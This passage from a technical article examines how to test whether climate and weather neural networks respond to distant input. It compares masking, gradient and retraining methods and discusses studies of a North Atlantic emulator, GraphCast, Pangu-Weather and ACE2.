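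They also changed sea temperature and wind in the eastern Pacific, the tropical North Atlantic and the tropical Indian Ocean, using the anomalies observed in each event. In every region, the predicted index changed by about as much as the gradient implied. This test is close to masking with realistic fills, and its result is good evidence that the network responds to distant oceans. There is no exact physical reference for this forecast, so the agreement with known mechanisms supports the physics only indirectly.

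### Poor sensitivities where forecasts are good

Higgs and colleagues studied a much smaller problem, the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three equations. Its state circles one of two lobes and crosses between them at irregular intervals. They trained a small network to forecast the state a short time ahead. Because the equations are known, they could compute correct values for several kinds of score.

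Signed gradients and signed gradient-times-input scores from the same network were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Most methods still agreed well with the physical calculation that used the same definition. Two maps from different methods can therefore look completely different even when both are correct.

Higgs and colleagues also found that the network's sensitivities could be least accurate where its forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly inside the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong sensitivities. Near the crossing between the lobes, the forecasts were worse but the sensitivities were closer to the true ones. The system has only three variables and no spatial grid, so it can't show whether distant dependences follow the same pattern. The finding does suggest that testers should choose cases from unstable conditions as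 well as calm ones.

### Adjoint studies of weather networks

In full-size weather models, the physical reference is only approximate. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) compares GraphCast and NeuralGCM with MPAS-A, a conventional weather model. NeuralGCM combines a physical solver with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation.

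One experiment disturbed the west-to-east wind at a single point in a jet stream and computed the forward-mode response after six hours, which is the infinitesimal version of a masking test. GraphCast and MPAS-A both responded downstream, but at different distances and strengths. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, but MPAS-A did not.

They then worked backwards from the temperature at one point to find which earlier conditions it was sensitive to. In MPAS-A, it was sensitive to earlier temperatures upstream, while in GraphCast it was sensitive only to the earlier temperature at the point itself. GraphCast's sensitivity to moisture extended upstream, but was about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A. NeuralGCM's sensitivity had a realistic upstream pattern, with noise at various heights.

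Tian and colleagues confirmed that the derivatives were correct by checking them against small finite changes. But some of the differences may have other explanations. GraphCast adds a predicted change to the current state, so copying that state forward could explain the response at the original point. A smooth bump would be a fairer test than a single-point spike. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out clouds and radiation, which could account for part of the gap in moisture. The comparison covers only one date and location.

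Other weather networks have given more realistic results. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 study of the storm Xynthia by Baño-Medina and colleagues. In that study, a spherical Fourier network and the adjoint of a physical model both identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main driver of the storm's growth.

Laloyaux and colleagues computed gradients for GraphDOP, a network that forecasts weather directly from observations. For surface pressure in Ireland during a storm in November 2022, the most influential satellite measurements lay just to the west in a one-day forecast and farther west in two- and three-day forecasts, as would be expected if the network follows weather systems as they move east. Another map distinguished measurements with exactly zero sensitivity, shown in grey, from the rest, shown in black.

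### A protocol that uses both

Gradients are better for finding possible distant influences, and masking is better for measuring them. A tester who already has a patch in mind can start with masking. Otherwise, the tester can search first:

1. Choose an output region, such as the sea off one coast. Run backward passes on about 20 cases, first with the region's mean and then with random signs.
2. Multiply each gradient by the standard deviation of the input at that cell, so that variables with different units are comparable. Average the absolute values over the cases.
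3. Check the derivatives. For a random direction p and a small step ε, F(x + εp) − F(x) should be close to εJp. The forward and backward calculations should also agree, which means that for random p and v, the dot product of Jp with v equals that of p with Jᵀv. In double precision, Tian and colleagues got agreement to 15 digits.
4. Mark the highest-scoring regions that are far from the output region. Add regions where a scientist would expect an effect, and a few with low scores, because gradients miss responses that have levelled off.
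5. Mask each region in new cases, with several fill values. In the cases used for the search, some regions will have scored highly by chance.
6. Compare the average change in the output region with the change that the gradient predicts, which is the gradient of the region's mean multiplied by d and added up over the patch.

The last comparison helps to explain the response. The values below are invented:

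| Change predicted from the gradient (°C) | Change measured by masking (°C) | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | −0.19 | The response is nearly proportional | Report both values |
| 0.00 | −0.20 | The response has levelled off at the intact input | Use integrated gradients with the masked input as baseline |
| −0.20 | 0.00 | The response reverses between the intact and masked inputs | Try other fills and small bumps |
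| 0.00 | 0.00 | Neither method found a response | Check the individual output cells, then test other cases |

Redundant inputs can still hide a dependence from both methods.

Koprolin and colleagues followed a similar sequence with Aurora, for a forecast of humidity over Zurich. Integrated gradients gave positive scores to temperatures southeast of the city and negative scores to a region near Lyon. They then used RISE, which masks many random parts of the input and records the changes in the output, and it highlighted similar regions. In forecasts several steps ahead, the highest scores moved to western France and northern Spain, which were upwind of Zurich. The results of the two methods looked similar in this single case, so these regions are good candidates for masking one at a time in other summers.

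## What a blank far field does and does not show

Xu and colleagues masked one region of their emulator's input, found a blank far field and concluded that the emulator neglects teleconnections. To get from such an image to "this network ignores distant information", a tester has to make several assumptions, and each can fail separately:

1. Masking the patch would also change nothing in other cases.
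2. No other distant region affects the output, alone or in combination.
3. The forecasts contain no information about distant conditions.

People often add a further claim, that distant input would not make the forecasts more accurate.

The problems below concern outputs that the patch could reach, because outside that reach the difference image is always blank.

### Inputs that stand in for each other

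*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a simple network in which masking one input at a time fails. The network has two inputs, a and b, and its output is min(1, a + b). When both inputs are 1, masking either one with zero leaves the output at 1. Masking both lowers it to 0, so the difference is −1.

The gradient is zero too, because a + b is 2 and a small change in either input keeps the sum above 1. Masking and gradients therefore both miss the dependence. Integrated gradients detect it if the baseline has both inputs masked. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises for the first half and then stays flat, so each input scores 0.5.

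In a climate network, a and b might be two ocean regions that usually warm together. A nearby region can also stand in for a distant one. The next table compares three toy networks with a nearby region n and two distant regions, f and g. Each region has the value 1, and the fill value is zero.

| Regions masked | Change in min(1, f + g) | Change in min(1, n + f) | Change in n |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
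| f and g | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| n | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| n, f and g | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Masking f alone gives a blank difference image for all three networks, although only the third ignores distant input. Masking both distant regions shows that the first network uses distant input. For the second network, masking f changes the output only when n is also masked.

In a nonlinear network, masking a patch can give a biased estimate of its Shapley value even when the patch is statistically independent of the rest of the input. Sarpong and Commey describe the estimate as unbiased under that condition. But suppose a network computes min(1, a + b), and masking sets an input to 0. When a and b are both 1, masking either one leaves the output unchanged, although each has a Shapley value of 0.5. This is true even if a and b vary independently from case to case.

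### Masking several regions together

Let D_A and D_B be the changes at an output cell when the tester masks regions A and B separately, and D_AB the change when they mask both. The interaction is

I = D_AB − D_A − D_B

It is zero when the two effects simply add up. For min(1, a + b) it is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1.

Ten candidate regions make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so it is quicker to start by masking all ten at once. If the output changes, the tester can then mask each half separately. If neither half changes the output on its own, regions in one half can substitute for regions in the other. A blank result with all ten masked is much stronger evidence that the network does not use them than ten separate blank results, although opposite effects can still cancel.

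Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, compared joint and separate masking in image classifiers. They built BagNet, a network that scores each small square of a photograph separately and averages the scores. Masks farther apart than the width of a square can't interact in such a network, so their joint effect on the averaged score equals the sum of their separate effects.

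Ordinary classifiers were tested for the same property by dividing photographs into squares and replacing every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one at a time and then all together. Replacing them all masked about a quarter of the image. The change in a classifier's output when all these squares were masked was then correlated with the sum of the changes when each was masked alone. VGG-16, a widely used classifier, showed few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

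This is reasonable evidence that single-patch tests miss more in deeper networks. But the correlation would still be perfect if the joint effect were always twice the sum, so a tester should report I itself. The squares were also as wide as the gaps between them, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of mask size.

Brendel and Bethge measured class scores before the network turned them into probabilities, and tests of segmentation networks should do the same. If masking lowers a pixel's score from 0 to -2, its probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If masking lowers the score from 8 to 6, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9975, and a difference image of the probabilities looks blank at that pixel.

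### Keeping only a neighbourhood

The reverse test keeps the input around one output cell and masks everything else. It covers all distant regions at once, so the tester doesn't need to guess which ones matter. To test several outputs per run, the tester can keep a larger window and read every output inside it that is at least the chosen distance from the window's edge.

If masking the distant input leaves the output unchanged, the neighbourhood was enough to produce that output, but this doesn't prove that the network ignores the distant input. In the table above, masking f doesn't change min(1, n + f) because n alone is enough, yet f would matter if n were zero. The tester can check for this by masking the neighbourhood alone, then masking the distant input as well. Any further change in the output comes from the distant input.

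Searching for the smallest sufficient region makes this worse. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) considers images with two patches, either of which is enough to produce the network's answer. A method that looks for the smallest region to keep should return only one of them. Methods that highlight both are not necessarily better, because some also highlight patches with no effect.

The size of the sufficient region is also a poor guide to how far away pixels can influence a network's output. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, trained classifiers with receptive fields from 11 to 227 pixels wide. They repeatedly cropped each image to 75% of its width and height, enlarged the crop to full size and checked whether the network still named the object. The network with the largest receptive field could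 name the object from the smallest part of the image. Enlarging the crops may have put the small-field networks at a disadvantage, since an 11-pixel window then covers fewer of the original pixels.

Keep-only masks remove far more of the input than ordinary patches do. On a 70 by 125 grid, keeping only a 41 by 41 window masks 81% of the cells. Layer masking might help in a convolutional network. Balasubramanian and Feizi used it to remove up to half of each photograph while keeping a ResNet-50's accuracy above 70%, but they removed scattered squares, which leaves some content in every part of the image.

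For a weather or climate network, a better fill is the whole distant field from another case, blended in at the window's edge. The tester can repeat this with 20 other cases. If the output in the middle of the window hardly varies across these fills, the neighbourhood determines it in the case being tested.

### Nearby cells that carry a distant signal

Redundancy is a property of the function a network computes, while correlation is a property of the data and can mislead a tester even when the network ignores the distant cells.

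Suppose next month's temperature at some location equals today's anomaly m in a distant pool of water, where m has a standard deviation of 1. The pool has already affected the air near the location, so a cell there holds m plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A network that uses only this nearby cell can explain 99% of the variation in the temperature. Masking the pool doesn't change the forecasts, which correctly shows that the network doesn't use those cells. But it would be misleading to conclude that the network has failed to learn the teleconnection, because its forecasts follow the pool almost perfectly.

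A correlation map leads to the opposite mistake. The forecasts in this example have a correlation of 0.995 with m, so the map would show a strong link to the pool even though the network never uses the pool's cells. Masking tests whether the network uses those cells by replacing them with data from another case and leaving the nearby cells intact, which breaks the correlation. If the output doesn't change, the information must be reaching the network some other way, and masking the nearby cells should change the output.

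Which of several correlated inputs a network uses may depend on the training run. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic data with controlled correlation. Stronger correlation could make attribution maps vary more, apparently because networks learned very different patterns to solve the same task. Testing several copies of a network trained from different random starting weights will show whether a blank far field is typical of the design or specific to one copy.

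Good accuracy doesn't show how a network reaches its answer either. Higgs and colleagues warn that when researchers select inputs by attribution score, the reduced network can stay accurate without reflecting the correct mechanism, especially if the discarded inputs were correlated with the ones they kept.

### Links that matter only in some states

A network may respond to a distant region only during a strong El Niño or in high winds. If such a state occurs in 5% of cases, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent cases will include it. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 cases. Twenty blank results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a response in up to 14% of cases. Consecutive months resemble each other, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent cases.

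Averaging over forecast lengths can hide much of the benefit of distant input, as it did for the thunderstorm network of Metzl and colleagues. They trained a second version, with the same number of adjustable weights, that also received the satellite and lightning maps shifted with the wind to the forecast time. This moved distant storms into the receptive field. Averaged over all forecast lengths, the skill score rose only from 0.320 to 0.324, or 1.25%. For three-hour forecasts it rose by 10.8%, and the benefit grew with wind speed.

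In one case over the Adriatic, the wind speed was 22 metres per second, which can carry a storm 160 km in two hours, while the receptive field extends only about 110 km to either side of a pixel. The original network missed the eastern part of the storm, but the version with shifted maps predicted it. A tester who looked only at calm days could easily have concluded that distant input was irrelevant to this task.

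Choosing cases by their conditions is more efficient than adding random ones. The tester can include cases with the strongest winds, cases with the largest anomalies in the patch, and cases in which scientists expect the link to be active, and report them separately.

### Whether distant input would improve accuracy

To find out whether distant input would improve accuracy, researchers have to retrain the network with different amounts of distant input and compare the errors.

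Wang, Uncu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Internal Tides from Balanced Motions with Deep Learning*, did this for internal tides, which are waves inside the ocean that form when tidal currents flow over underwater topography. Their U-Net takes a map of sea surface height from a simulation and estimates the part caused by these waves. The main network halves the grid four times. Two shallower ones halve it twice, and one of these has dilated kernels to extend its reach. These are the scores in the middle of a turbulent current, where the task is hardest:

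| Network | Receptive field (cells) | Width (km) | Correlation with the truth | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 44 × 44 | 176 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Shallow, dilated | 68 × 68 | 272 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Main | about 200 × 200 | about 800 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The two shallow networks have the same depth and almost the same number of weights, so comparing them is the cleanest test. Widening the receptive field from 176 to 272 km recovered most of the lost accuracy. The researchers trained each shallow network five times and found little variation between runs. But they used the test data to choose which saved version of each network to score, so the absolute scores may be slightly too high.

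They also measured the main network's response with gradients. On average, 95% of the total gradient fell within a radius of 78 cells. The dilated network reaches only about 34 cells in each direction, yet it was nearly as accurate. A network can therefore respond to distant input that makes little difference to its accuracy.

dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, carried out a larger comparison for networks that mark blood vessels in images. They trained 160 versions of a U-Net, three times each, on microscope images of mouse brains and photographs of human retinas. The versions differed in kernel size, dilation and how much they shrank the grid. Larger kernels improved the results until the average kernel was about three pixels wide. The effective receptive field levelled off at about 20 pixels, although the architecture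 often allowed much more.

In a second experiment, they kept the architecture fixed and trained it on separate image patches from 4 to 512 pixels wide. Patch size limits the information available to the network, whatever its receptive field. Accuracy stopped improving at 32 pixels on the microscope images but was still improving at 512 pixels on the retinal photographs. They suggest that this is because a retina has a global layout, with landmarks such as the optic disc, but they did not test this.

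Most pixels in a small patch are also close to an edge. In a 32-pixel patch, 86% are less than 10 pixels from one, so the surrounding context is often cut off on at least one side. Some of the improvement with larger patches may come from having a smaller share of pixels near an edge. This can't fully explain the improvement on the retinal photographs, because the microscope images have the same problem and their accuracy levelled off.

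### Capacity and training

Larger kernels usually give a network more weights as well as more reach. A 7×7 kernel has 49 weights per input channel, compared with 9 for a 3×3 kernel. Comparing kernel sizes across the 160 vessel networks therefore can't fully separate the effects of context and capacity. The dilated versions are more informative because dilation adds reach without adding weights, and it brought no clear improvement.

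Farahat and colleagues controlled for capacity by widening a network with a small receptive field until it had as many weights as their largest network. Its accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below that of the network with the large receptive field. A larger field helped much more on line drawings, which have no texture, than on photographs of animals.

They also warn that higher accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses the arrangement of distant features, because it might just be collecting more local evidence. To check, they froze networks with small receptive fields and trained additional layers to combine the networks' outputs across the whole image, which raised accuracy. When they shuffled the positions of those outputs before training the additional layers, the gain disappeared for animal photographs and shrank for drawings, so some of the benefit depended on where the features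 were.

Training settings can affect a network's accuracy as much as its reach does. Earlier work on the internal-tide problem had rejected U-Nets because they performed poorly. Wang and colleagues traced this to keeping the learning rate, the size of each update to the weights, constant during training. When they varied it periodically, a U-Net matched the more complex network used before. If the two networks had also differed in receptive field, readers could easily have blamed the difference in accuracy on that.

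Stopping training early could also leave a far field blank that would otherwise have shown a response, because effective receptive fields often grow during training. Comparing networks after the same number of training steps isn't necessarily fair, since a larger network may need more. It is safer to train each network until its error on validation data stops falling, and to repeat the training several times.

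More distant input can even make a network less accurate. *Learning dynamical systems with hit-and-run random feature maps* (2025) describes models that predict each region from its own state and those of its neighbours. In tests with many variables, they far outperformed models that received the whole state. But restricting the input also allowed much wider models, so locality alone may not explain the difference. If a network does no better with more distant input, that input may be useless, or the network may have lacked the data or capacity to learn from it. Planting a known distant link in the training data, as described earlier, helps distinguish these possibilities.

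### Distant responses to unfamiliar masks

A distant response can also be misleading, because unfamiliar masks cause the missingness bias described earlier. *Patch Shortcuts* describes experiments in which Rosenfeld and colleagues inserted or moved objects in photographs, which affected how a network detected other objects far away.

If the output changes when an object is transplanted into the distant region, that region can influence the output, but it may not do so in ordinary images, which contain no transplanted objects.

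Masking single patches tends to miss real dependences when inputs are redundant. Joint and keep-only masks address this, but they cover more of the input and so are more likely to produce responses that falsely suggest a dependence. If only the joint mask produces a response, the small bumps recommended earlier can't confirm it, because they don't remove the redundancy. The tester should then fill all the masked regions with real data from other cases and check that the result doesn't depend on one particular donor case.

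### Combining masking and retraining

In the table below, "retraining" means comparing networks of similar capacity with and without access to distant input. The conclusions apply only to the kinds of cases tested.

| Masking result | Retraining result | What the combination supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single patches blank, joint masks not tried | Not done | The network doesn't respond to those patches while the rest of the input is intact |
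| Single patches blank, joint masks change the output | Distant access improves accuracy | Distant regions stand in for each other, and the information they carry is useful |
| Single and joint masks blank | Not done | The network probably ignores distant input, though nearby cells may carry the same signal |
| Single and joint masks blank | Distant access makes no difference | The network probably ignores distant input and loses little by doing so |
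| Single and joint masks blank | Distant access improves accuracy | This network is missing useful distant information |
| Distant response with several realistic fills | Distant access improves accuracy | The network uses distant input, and it probably helps |
| Distant response with several realistic fills | Distant access makes no difference | The network responds to distant input but could do as well without it |
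| Distant response with one artificial fill only | Either result | The response may be a reaction to the mask, so the masking test needs repeating |

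## What the test has found in climate and weather networks

In published tests, the North Atlantic emulator did not respond to distant input, but several newer climate and weather networks did. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers ran the tests. Xu and colleagues describe their emulator's design in enough detail to work out how much its lack of response to distant input can prove.

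### The test on the North Atlantic emulator

The training data came from an 800-year simulation by CESM2, a physics-based global climate model, with outside influences held fixed. The emulator uses its 36 monthly maps to predict the sea temperature one, six or nine months after the last map. It is a DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers are grouped into blocks. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

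Xu and colleagues first used DeepLIFT, a gradient-based attribution method, with an all-zero baseline to score every cell of the 36 input maps for one output location at a time. They did this for three locations in a single example, then averaged the scores over the whole training set for several ocean locations. The high scores always lay close to the chosen location. One-month forecasts for ocean cells relied most on the latest month, while longer forecasts drew on more of the earlier ones.

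They had also tried integrated gradients and DeepLiftShap, and found the three sets of maps almost identical. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods are closely related. DeepLiftShap averages DeepLIFT scores over several baselines, so it is the same calculation as DeepLIFT when every baseline is zero. DeepLIFT, in turn, is an approximation of integrated gradients.

The researchers ran the masking test to confirm the heatmaps. They found that masking a region had "literally zero" influence on the rest of the image beyond a thin rim around the mask. They concluded that the emulator neglects teleconnections. This contradicted the climate scientist's expectations, so they considered adding a linear layer to the network.

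Their abstract also suggests that teleconnections play a negligible role in the climate itself at these scales. The test can't support that, because it measures the network, not the ocean. The input also covers only the North Atlantic, so it excludes the tropical Pacific, where El Niño, the best-known source of teleconnections, occurs.

### How far the emulator could reach

The appendix lists the kernel size and stride of each stage, so a reader can trace one output cell back to the input, as described earlier for U-Nets. It lists one 3×3 convolution in the last upsampling stage, but the stage's 34,524 weights match a 1×1 convolution followed by two 3×3 ones. Counting all three convolutions also brings the total to the 20 layers given in the main text.

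| Going back through | Width in cells of that stage's grid | Input cells per step on that grid |
|---|---|---|
| Last two 3×3 convolutions | 5 | 1 |
| Second upsampling (copying cells) | 3 | 2 |
| Third dense block, three 3×3 convolutions | 9 | 2 |
| 3×3 convolution after the first upsampling | 11 | 2 |
| First upsampling (copying cells) | 6 | 4 |
| Middle dense block, six 3×3 convolutions | 18 | 4 |
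| 3×3 convolution with stride 2 | 37 | 2 |
| First dense block, three 3×3 convolutions | 43 | 2 |
| 5×5 convolution with stride 2 | 89 | 1 |

The receptive field is therefore about 89 by 89 cells, or roughly 44 cells to either side. The reach varies from 41 to 47 cells, depending on how the output cell lines up with the coarse grid. The main text describes bicubic upsampling instead of copying. This method computes each new cell from four coarse cells along each axis, which would widen the receptive field to between 105 and 109 cells.

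At roughly one degree per cell, 44 cells is enough to connect the water off Newfoundland with the water off Ireland. If the patch was 11 cells wide and in the middle of the grid, it could have affected 99 of the 125 columns and all 70 rows, or 79% of the output. The architecture guarantees a blank difference image only in the remaining 21%. For a patch in a corner, the guaranteed blank area is about 65% of the grid.

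A receptive field 89 cells wide doesn't fit into 70 rows, so every output cell's receptive field runs into the zero padding at the top or bottom. A tester therefore can't avoid the padding by keeping only unaffected outputs. Zero padding can weaken or distort responses near the edges, but it can't explain a response that is missing everywhere.

### How strong a distant response to expect

The bell-curve estimate described earlier gives a rough idea of how the emulator's influence fades before training. Each convolution contributes a variance of (k² − 1)/12, multiplied by the square of the number of input cells per step on its grid:

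- The 5×5 convolution adds 2.
- The first and third dense blocks add 8 each.
- The six convolutions of the middle block add 64.
- The 3×3 convolutions next to the middle block add 2.7 each.
- The last two convolutions add 1.3 together.

The total is 88.7, so one standard deviation is about 9 cells. An input cell 20 cells away has about 10% of the centre's weight, and one 30 cells away has 0.6%. On a linear colour scale with 256 steps centred on zero, one step is 0.8% of the largest change. A response more than about 30 cells away would therefore look like zero even if the emulator's influence faded exactly as estimated.

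The real spread is probably narrower, because this estimate ignores the shortcuts in the dense blocks. Of the 192 channels that leave the middle block, 96 are copies of its input that skip its convolutions. The standard deviation is only 5 cells for a route that bypasses the middle block, and about 3 for one that bypasses all three blocks. An untrained copy of this emulator might therefore also show little more than a narrow rim. Xu and colleagues don't report testing one, so it isn't clear whether the emulator became local through training or was local from the start.

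### Why the task favours nearby input

The way they prepared the data also strongly favored relying on nearby input. To study year-to-year changes, they replaced each month's temperature with a twelve-month moving average. Consecutive averages share eleven of their twelve months.

| Forecast length | Months that the target shares with the last input map | Correlation if months were otherwise independent |
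|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 of 12 | 0.92 |
| 6 months | 6 of 12 | 0.50 |
| 9 months | 3 of 12 | 0.25 |

In a one-month forecast, the same cell in the last input map already contains most of the answer. A network can get a low error by copying that cell and adjusting it slightly, so a distant region can only help with the small part that is new. This overlap between the last input map and the answer shrinks in longer forecasts, so the nine-month forecasts would be a much better place to look for teleconnections. The shrinking overlap may also partly explain why longer forecasts drew on more of the earlier months.

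A weak distant link might also be hard to learn from only 1,280 training examples. Examples from neighbouring months are very similar, so they add much less information than the same number of independent ones.

### What the report of the test leaves out

Xu and colleagues show one masked region in one example. They don't state several details that a reader needs to interpret the result:

| Not stated | Why it matters |
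|---|---|
| Fill value | If it was close to the original data, masking barely changed the input |
| Size of the patch | The coarsest grid combines many input cells, so a very small patch could have little effect there |
| Months masked | The other months may have supplied the same information |
| Number of cases and regions tested | The region may matter only in some years, or other regions may matter more |
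| Colour scale | A linear scale hides weak responses |
| Forecast length | One-month forecasts have the least need for distant input |

The choice of which months to mask could matter most. The figure shows the masked map for the earliest month, 36 months before the target in a one-month forecast. If the researchers masked only that map, the emulator still had the next month's map, which shares eleven of its twelve months. Masking would then have removed almost no information, so a blank far field would mean very little. If they masked all 36 maps, the test was much stronger. The change inside the patch could help show which they did, because an emulator that relies on nearby input should respond strongly there when it loses the region's whole history.

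Some of the blank area is also uninformative because the researchers set land to zero after the run.

### What the result supports

The emulator probably relies mainly on nearby input. The averaged heatmaps are better evidence for this than the difference image, because they cover the whole training set. The masking test adds one example, in which a real change to the input had no visible effect outside a narrow rim, even at distances the architecture could reach. It is still unknown whether the emulator ignores every distant region. Finding out whether it would forecast better if it used them requires retraining.

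The linear layer would solve only part of the problem. It would let the emulator use links longer than 44 cells and give distant cells a direct route to the output. But the emulator could already reach 44 cells and showed no sign of using that full range, so a lack of reach doesn't explain the blank at shorter distances. A linear layer connecting every cell to every other at full resolution would also need about 77 million weights per channel, compared with about 606,000 in the whole emulator. On the coarsest grid, which has 18 by 32 cells, the layer would need about 332,000 weights per channel.

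Other convolutional networks use much more of their receptive fields. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) describes a network that predicts rain over Korea from radar images. Its receptive field extends about 200 km in each direction, and attribution scores averaged over 75 samples gave an effective radius of about 150 km. The effective receptive field was also skewed to the west, where Korea's weather usually comes from. An untrained network would have a symmetric bell curve, so the skew is good evidence that training shaped how this network uses distant input.

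### One pass and many steps

The North Atlantic emulator makes its forecast in one pass. Most weather networks forecast a short step ahead and use the output as the next input, so a change can cross the map over several passes even if each one carries it only a short way.

Take a network that copies each cell from its left-hand neighbour. Masking one cell changes one output cell, right next to the patch, and the rest of the difference image is blank. After 50 passes, the change is 50 cells away. In general, a network that reaches R cells in one pass can reach n × R cells in n passes. For small changes, the overall dependence matrix is the product of the matrices of the individual steps:

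dₙ ≈ Jₙ₋₁ … J₁J₀d₀

Here d₀ is the change in the first input, dₙ is the change after n steps, and each J is the Jacobian matrix at one step.

Real signals can't travel far in six hours, as Pereira and colleagues calculated, so a tester should expect a good weather network to show a blank far field after one six-hour step. But if a network produces its whole forecast in one pass, any distant influence has to appear in that pass, which is possible if the architecture allows it. The El Niño network that Chen and colleagues studied predicts a temperature index directly from twelve months of maps, and its gradients were consistent with known precursors of El Niño.

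How long the tester maintains the change also matters. An ordinary masking test changes the input once. In many climate experiments, the researchers keep a region of sea warm at every step. Suppose a distant output keeps 90% of its change from one step to the next, and the warm region adds 0.1 at every step in which it is present:

| Steps | Region warm for the first step only | Region kept warm |
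|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

When the region is kept warm, the change approaches 1, ten times the effect of a single step. An influence too weak to detect in one pass can become obvious when the warming lasts.

Two long runs that start almost the same eventually have different weather everywhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that larger disturbances grew exponentially for several days in AI models as well as in physics-based ones. After a few weeks, a difference image for a single day mostly shows differences between unrelated weather patterns. To find the lasting effect of a warm patch, researchers have to average over many years. The year-to-year variation that remains in those averages limits how small an effect they can detect, and it is usually far larger than rounding errors.

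### Local disturbances in Pangu-Weather

Hakim and Masanam designed their experiments so that weather differences wouldn't hide the effect. They started from the average state of the atmosphere for a season, x̄. A forecast network N would normally change even this state a little, by N(x̄) − x̄. They subtracted that drift at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Without a disturbance, the state stays at x̄, so any departure from x̄ comes from the disturbance. The disturbance is either a change to the starting state or f, a fixed change added at every step. Subtracting x̄ from the result therefore gives a difference image without running a second forecast.

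They had expected an immediate global response, but the effects spread outwards in all four experiments:

- **Tropical heating.** The weak heat source described earlier warmed the air near the equator by 0.1 K a day, centred on 120°E. Waves spread into both hemispheres, and by day 20 the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface had changed by more than 100 metres in places. The waves were stronger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter.
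- **A Pacific storm.** They added a low-pressure disturbance centred east of Japan that faded to zero 2,000 km from its centre. Four days later, the leading edge of a wave train had reached western North America, about 7,000 km from the centre. A surface cyclone had also developed.
- **Wind adjusting to pressure.** They lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres in one area and left the wind unchanged. Air first flowed towards the low, then turned until it blew nearly along the height contours after six hours, as the Earth's rotation would cause it to do.
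- **An Atlantic hurricane.** They added lows of different strengths to the summer average. Lows weaker than about 5 hPa didn't intensify, while stronger ones grew quickly. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had previously grown decayed.

The wind experiment is the most relevant to a one-pass test. Pangu-Weather consists of separate networks for steps of one, three, six and 24 hours, and the experiment used the first three. Although these networks were trained separately, together they produced a consistent sequence. In a similar experiment on the equator, however, the rate of change jumped when the forecast switched from one network to another, so a tester could mistake the effect of a switch for a sudden response.

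The hurricane experiment shows why the strength of a disturbance matters. A tester who used only a weak low would see no lasting effect, although a stronger one in the same place would produce a hurricane.

These results are good evidence that most of the response spreads at realistic speeds, but they don't rule out a faint immediate response elsewhere. The map for day 5 of the heating experiment has contours every 0.3 metres and leaves out the zero contour, so a smaller change across the rest of the globe wouldn't appear. Hakim and Masanam describe the agreement as qualitative because they compared their results with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model.

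Researchers have since used the same approach on an ocean-wave network. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes placing a small area of swell in an otherwise calm ocean. The network moved the wave energy realistically, even though this state was far outside its training data.

A test based on forecast error found weaker evidence of distant influence. *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models* (2025) kept a network's forecast close to the real weather in the tropics and measured whether forecasts improved elsewhere. After eight days, the benefit extended only 10 to 15 degrees beyond the tropical zone. Errors fell by up to 5% in some places farther away, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is consistent with the heating experiment, since the tropics can influence distant weather without that influence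 explaining much of the forecast error after eight days.

### Warming patches of sea in ACE2

The Ai2 Climate Emulator, or ACE, predicts the global atmosphere in six-hour steps and can run stably for decades. Its second version is ACE2. The network receives sea temperature as an input at every step and doesn't predict it, so a tester can warm a patch of sea and keep it warm for years.

Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, did this with three versions of the emulator. They used 109 overlapping patches that covered the oceans. They warmed each patch by 2 K at the centre, tapering to zero at the edge, and ran the emulator for twelve years. They then repeated the run with the patch cooled by the same amount. For each run, they averaged the last ten years and subtracted a 20-year run without the patch. The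 patch runs total 2,616 simulated years, and each twelve-year run takes about 17,500 passes through the network.

The measured quantity was the net radiation at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe. Each patch therefore gives one number, and these numbers form a map on the input grid, like an occlusion heat map. Each number combines effects near the patch with effects far away.

One pattern in the map does suggest a distant link. In physics-based models, warming the western Pacific also warms the air high above the eastern Pacific. This makes the air there more stable, so more low clouds form and reflect sunlight. Warming the western Pacific therefore increases the energy Earth loses to space. ACE2 trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, reproduced the sign of this effect. Its map broadly resembled the average of five physics-based models, though its local effects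 were weaker.

The other two versions were trained on simulations in which sea temperatures repeated the same yearly cycle. One still gave a similar map, but the other gave a noisy map whose pattern resembled the layout of the patches. Extending the runs to 30 years didn't help.

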